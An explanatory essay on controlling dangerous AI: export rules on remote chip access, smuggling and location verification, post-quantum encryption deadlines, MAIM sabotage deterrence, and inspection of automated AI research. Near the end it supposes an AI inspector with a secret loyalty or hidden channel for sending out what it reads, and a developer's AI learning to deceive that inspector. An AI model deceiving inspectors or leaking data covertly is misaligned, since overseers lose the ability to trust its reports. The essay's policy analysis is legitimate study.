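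The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China for years, so some Chinese companies rent them in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it will give a company based in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. Data centres that share work count together towards this limit, which is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

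That is far too few chips to train a leading model, but it may be plenty to run a stolen one. If each chip generates 500 tokens a second, 750 chips generate about 32 billion a day. Chan and colleagues use a figure of 500,000 tokens for a one-day research task, so the chips could do the daily work of about 65,000 researchers. The speed is a guess, but at a tenth of it they could still do the work of about 6,500.

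Smugglers also get around the controls. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald describes how shell companies import chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabel them, ship them to China and then disappear. He says the shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. Nvidia calls the diversion "a drop in the ocean" beside the computing power China already has. If that is right, chip controls can do little to stop the Chinese government from running a stolen model. They would still be a serious obstacle for a criminal group, which starts with no computing power.

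One way to catch chip smugglers is to check each chip's location remotely. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with a code that proves its identity. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the reply 5 milliseconds after sending the signal, the signal and reply together travelled at most 1,500 kilometres, so the chip is at most 750 kilometres away and can't be in China. A smuggler could only make the chip seem further away, by delaying the reply.

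The American semiconductor industry association called tracking requirements unproven and possibly unworkable. But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports them, says Nvidia staff privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this. The company has tracking software that covers more than 100,000 chips, and it now plans to require cloud providers outside the United States to install it. Nvidia also plans to inspect some sites in person. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not said what happens to a customer who refuses.

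Congress may soon make chip tracking compulsory. On 3 December, the last lawmaker who had to agree approved adding the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The defence bill has passed every year for half a century, but this one was not yet law. Tracking would show where a diverted chip is but would not disable it. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before operating.

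Governments can also loosen controls. In January 2026 the US government stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for certain chips bound for China and began judging each application separately, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the November rule removed an export control on the weights of the most advanced models, although the government had never enforced that control. The AI Overwatch Act, another measure in the defence bill, would give Congress more say over such changes. This could make it harder for future administrations to relax the rules, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

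Governments can also look for the data centres. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts. A site that size needs its own heavy power lines and cooling equipment, which are visible in satellite images and to electricity companies. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose the chips they import and the power they use. But 750 chips need only about one megawatt, as much as many ordinary factories. And an inspector who finds a large data centre still doesn't know whether it is serving customers or improving a stolen model.

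All these measures weaken as AI needs less compute. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today, and that the authorities can reliably prevent anyone from secretly using more than 750. If better methods halve the requirement every eight months, as they did on average between 2012 and 2023, it will fall to 750 in about 4.7 years. At the more recent estimate of 4.5 months, that will take about 2.6 years. Governments could respond by lowering the limit, but they would then have to watch many more universities and businesses. So chip controls can delay a small group by years, but they hardly constrain a government that has its own chips.

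### Can defenders finish first?

Defenders can use the delay to remove the weakness an attacker would exploit. This can take a long time even when everyone has been warned, as the replacement of today's public-key encryption shows. The new methods, called post-quantum cryptography, are supposed to withstand attacks by both quantum and ordinary computers. US deadlines for the switch come mainly from *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed in June, months before AI companies told the government about new weaknesses in current encryption.

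| Who has to act | What they have to replace | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Department of War | Encryption it can upgrade through software | End of 2029 (a target) |
| Federal agencies, for their most important systems | Methods for agreeing on secret keys | End of 2030 |
| Federal agencies, for the same systems | Digital signatures | End of 2031 |
| Federal contractors | Encryption that doesn't meet the new standards | End of 2030, under a rule the government still has to propose |
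| Private operators of power, water and other infrastructure | Whatever they decide to replace | None in the order, which offers help with planning |

ExecutiveGov reported the Department of War's target. The order's deadlines for agencies don't cover national security systems, such as military command networks, but the NSA has told those responsible for them to speed up immediately.

A good reason to replace the methods for agreeing on keys before the signatures is that spies are already recording encrypted messages they hope to read later. Suppose a foreign ministry sends a message in 2027 that has to stay secret for 20 years, and replaces its encryption at the end of 2030. If an attack on the old encryption becomes practical in 2035, a spy who recorded the message can read it, because the upgrade protects only messages sent after it. A forged signature, by contrast, is mostly useful against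 a system that still accepts the old signatures, so replacing them in time prevents most of the harm.

Signatures are harder to replace, though, because the checking is sometimes built into hardware. Many devices check a digital signature before installing an update, to confirm that it came from the manufacturer. An attacker who could forge the signature could install anything. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, the parts that do this checking may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. The NSA tells operators to plan to replace the hardware, and to isolate and monitor any system they can't fix immediately. Old equipment makes the change difficult in American air traffic control, among other systems.

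Software that a few companies control changes much faster. Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances* reports that 73% of the human internet traffic reaching Cloudflare's network already uses post-quantum encryption. But this figure measures traffic rather than machines, and a controller in a power station may send very little traffic. Qryptonic (2025), which sells help with such upgrades, cites a US standards agency's finding that an earlier switch between encryption methods took 23 years. At that pace, a switch that began in 2026 would end in 2049.

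The deadlines also assume that quantum computers are the main danger. Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey, quoted by WPXI, says that useful quantum computers could arrive before 2031 and that AI may find flaws in the replacement encryption too. The NSA therefore wants new equipment to have spare memory and processing power, so that its owners can change the encryption again without buying new machines. This costs more now, but the expense seems well worth it when AI can find new attacks in a week.

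A finished repair stops every attacker, from a lone criminal to an intelligence agency. Vaccines protect people less completely, and more slowly because someone has to make and give every dose. At 20 million people a day, vaccinating eight billion would take 400 days. An outbreak that began with 100 cases and doubled every week would pass three million cases in 15 weeks.

Defenders also usually know which encryption to replace before anyone attacks it, but they may not know which virus to vaccinate against until people fall ill. Governments can still pay for some countermeasures in advance, as Chan and colleagues recommend.

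### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Chip controls and repairs are least reassuring when a powerful state is using AI to try to dominate others. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states deter this by threatening to disable any AI project aimed at domination. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking one another because each could destroy the other in return. They think states are already in this situation, whether or not those states have recognised it.

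A state would first spy on a rival's AI project, then secretly sabotage it so that the AI turned out worse than expected. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's computers or power supply, and as a last resort bomb the site or threaten something else the rival valued. Hendrycks and colleagues think the target could do little to protect itself. Building a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as an ordinary one, could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and would not keep out hackers or disloyal employees.

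A simple game in which two states each choose whether to race shows how the threat might work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use it to set out the usual case for racing, which they then reject.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 3 for you, 3 for the rival | 0 for you, 4 for the rival |
| You race | 4 for you, 0 for the rival | 2 for you, 2 for the rival |

Each state gets a higher payoff by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they held back. Suppose that a state racing alone faces a probability p of sabotage that leaves it with nothing. Its expected payoff is then 4(1 − p), which is less than 3 if p is above 25%. In that case it does better to hold back, as long as its rival does too. The payoffs are meant only to rank the outcomes, so 25% is not an estimate, but the example shows that the threat of sabotage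 can deter a state even if the sabotage might fail.

The threat requires a state to notice that its rival is racing, and automated research makes that hard. A company can switch a data centre from serving customers to improving AI without changing the building. Even METR, which had inside access to Anthropic, was unsure how much of the company's acceleration came from AI. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge this with less help, and perhaps within weeks if progress had sped up. Hendrycks and colleagues expect spying to be easy, since most AI companies rely on ordinary phones and messaging software. But even a spy who reads every message may learn only what the company's own researchers believe.

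The second objection is that sabotage could start a war. Training runs sometimes fail for ordinary reasons, which makes sabotage easier to hide but also means that a government could blame a rival for a failure that nobody caused. And if the target never finds out about the sabotage, it won't be deterred from trying again. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to say in advance how they would respond to each kind of threat, and to build large data centres far from cities. This would reduce misunderstandings and casualties, but the last steps of escalation still involve attacking the territory of a state that may have nuclear weapons.

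MAIM also works only while data centres are easy to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in a 1972 treaty to limit their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Leaving data centres open to sabotage conflicts with protecting the weights, since hackers who can get in to spoil a training run can probably also steal the trained model.

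Finally, some people have little to lose from sabotage. A terrorist group may have no large data centre to attack, and an apocalyptic cult might welcome the war. A company executive planning a coup at home might not believe that foreign governments would notice in time. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that deterrence requires keeping dangerous AI in the hands of rational actors, and rely on chip controls to do this. If AI needs fewer chips each year, more people will be able to run dangerous systems in places nobody knows to attack. Even against a state, destroying one data centre doesn't destroy copies of the weights stored elsewhere. MAIM is therefore more plausible against a government that needs a few enormous sites to get ahead than against a thief who already has a finished model.

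### What could inspectors check?

States could also agree to slow down and let inspectors check that they have. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary pause would last, because armed forces want the abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger it, and because without inspections each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more hopeful about cooperation. They argue that racing makes sense if the opponent is certain to race, but that such certainty is implausible and that a state's own behaviour affects what its opponent does.

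In September 2026, Chan and colleagues suggested several limits that governments could set on automated AI research. A company might have to maintain certain safety measures, such as close monitoring of its AI researchers, or limit how much its models' abilities grow in a given period. Some systems might be allowed to run only on networks with no outside connection. Governments could also arrange with data centres to pause particular research jobs in an emergency.

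Inspectors could check much of this by counting a data centre's chips, comparing its electricity use with its records, looking at how much compute goes to customers, experiments and AI researchers, and testing new models before the company uses them. They wouldn't need to look at every job in the records. If 1% of the jobs broke the agreement, a random sample of 500 would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one that did.

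But a sample is useful only if the records are complete and the inspectors can recognise a forbidden job. Recognising one may be hard, because an AI agent that repairs a customer's program and one that improves the company's training code both write code. Even a small share of the work could be a lot of research. If OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million expert-level researchers, as estimated, 1% would be 200,000. A country could also do the research at an undeclared site or rent chips abroad.

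Inspectors might have even more trouble with better methods, because a chip becomes more useful when someone improves the software it runs. Nuclear inspectors don't have this problem, since they can weigh uranium and a kilogram of it doesn't become more powerful over time. A company could break a limit on its models' abilities without adding any chips, even by accident if a researcher had a good idea, and inspectors would find out only if they tested the right model.

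An inspector who examines the code closely enough to find such a change may learn the method and take it home. Klaus Fuchs's job at Los Alamos gave him the same kind of access, and a government could easily make one of its spies an inspector. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using an AI system instead, an idea they call speculative but increasingly plausible. The system would read the code and commands inside the facility and report only whether it was complying. A yes or no reveals very little about a method, far less than a long report with reasons could.

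This would be difficult because both countries would have to trust the same AI. If one of them built it, the other would worry that it had a secret loyalty or a hidden way to send out what it read. They could build it together and erase it after each inspection, but the inspected developer's AI might still learn how to deceive it. Such inspections would be most useful for answering simple questions, such as whether a facility is training a new model at all.

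None of this is a working agreement yet. In September, Chan and colleagues still wrote of "potential future agreements". They said governments should prepare tools for checking such agreements, and recommended funding for research on verification. The chip rules that the United States adopted in November restrict who can use computing power, but don't limit how fast American companies may improve their own AI. Some companies' policies could require them to pause, but Anthropic has dropped its commitment to do so.

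A government could also misuse its power to slow AI down. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed rules might let it hold back every company except one it favours. That company would get further ahead while the others obeyed the limit, and the rules would help create the concentrated power they were meant to prevent. To make this harder, inspectors would need the right to enter the favoured company too, and courts or a legislature would need to see their findings.
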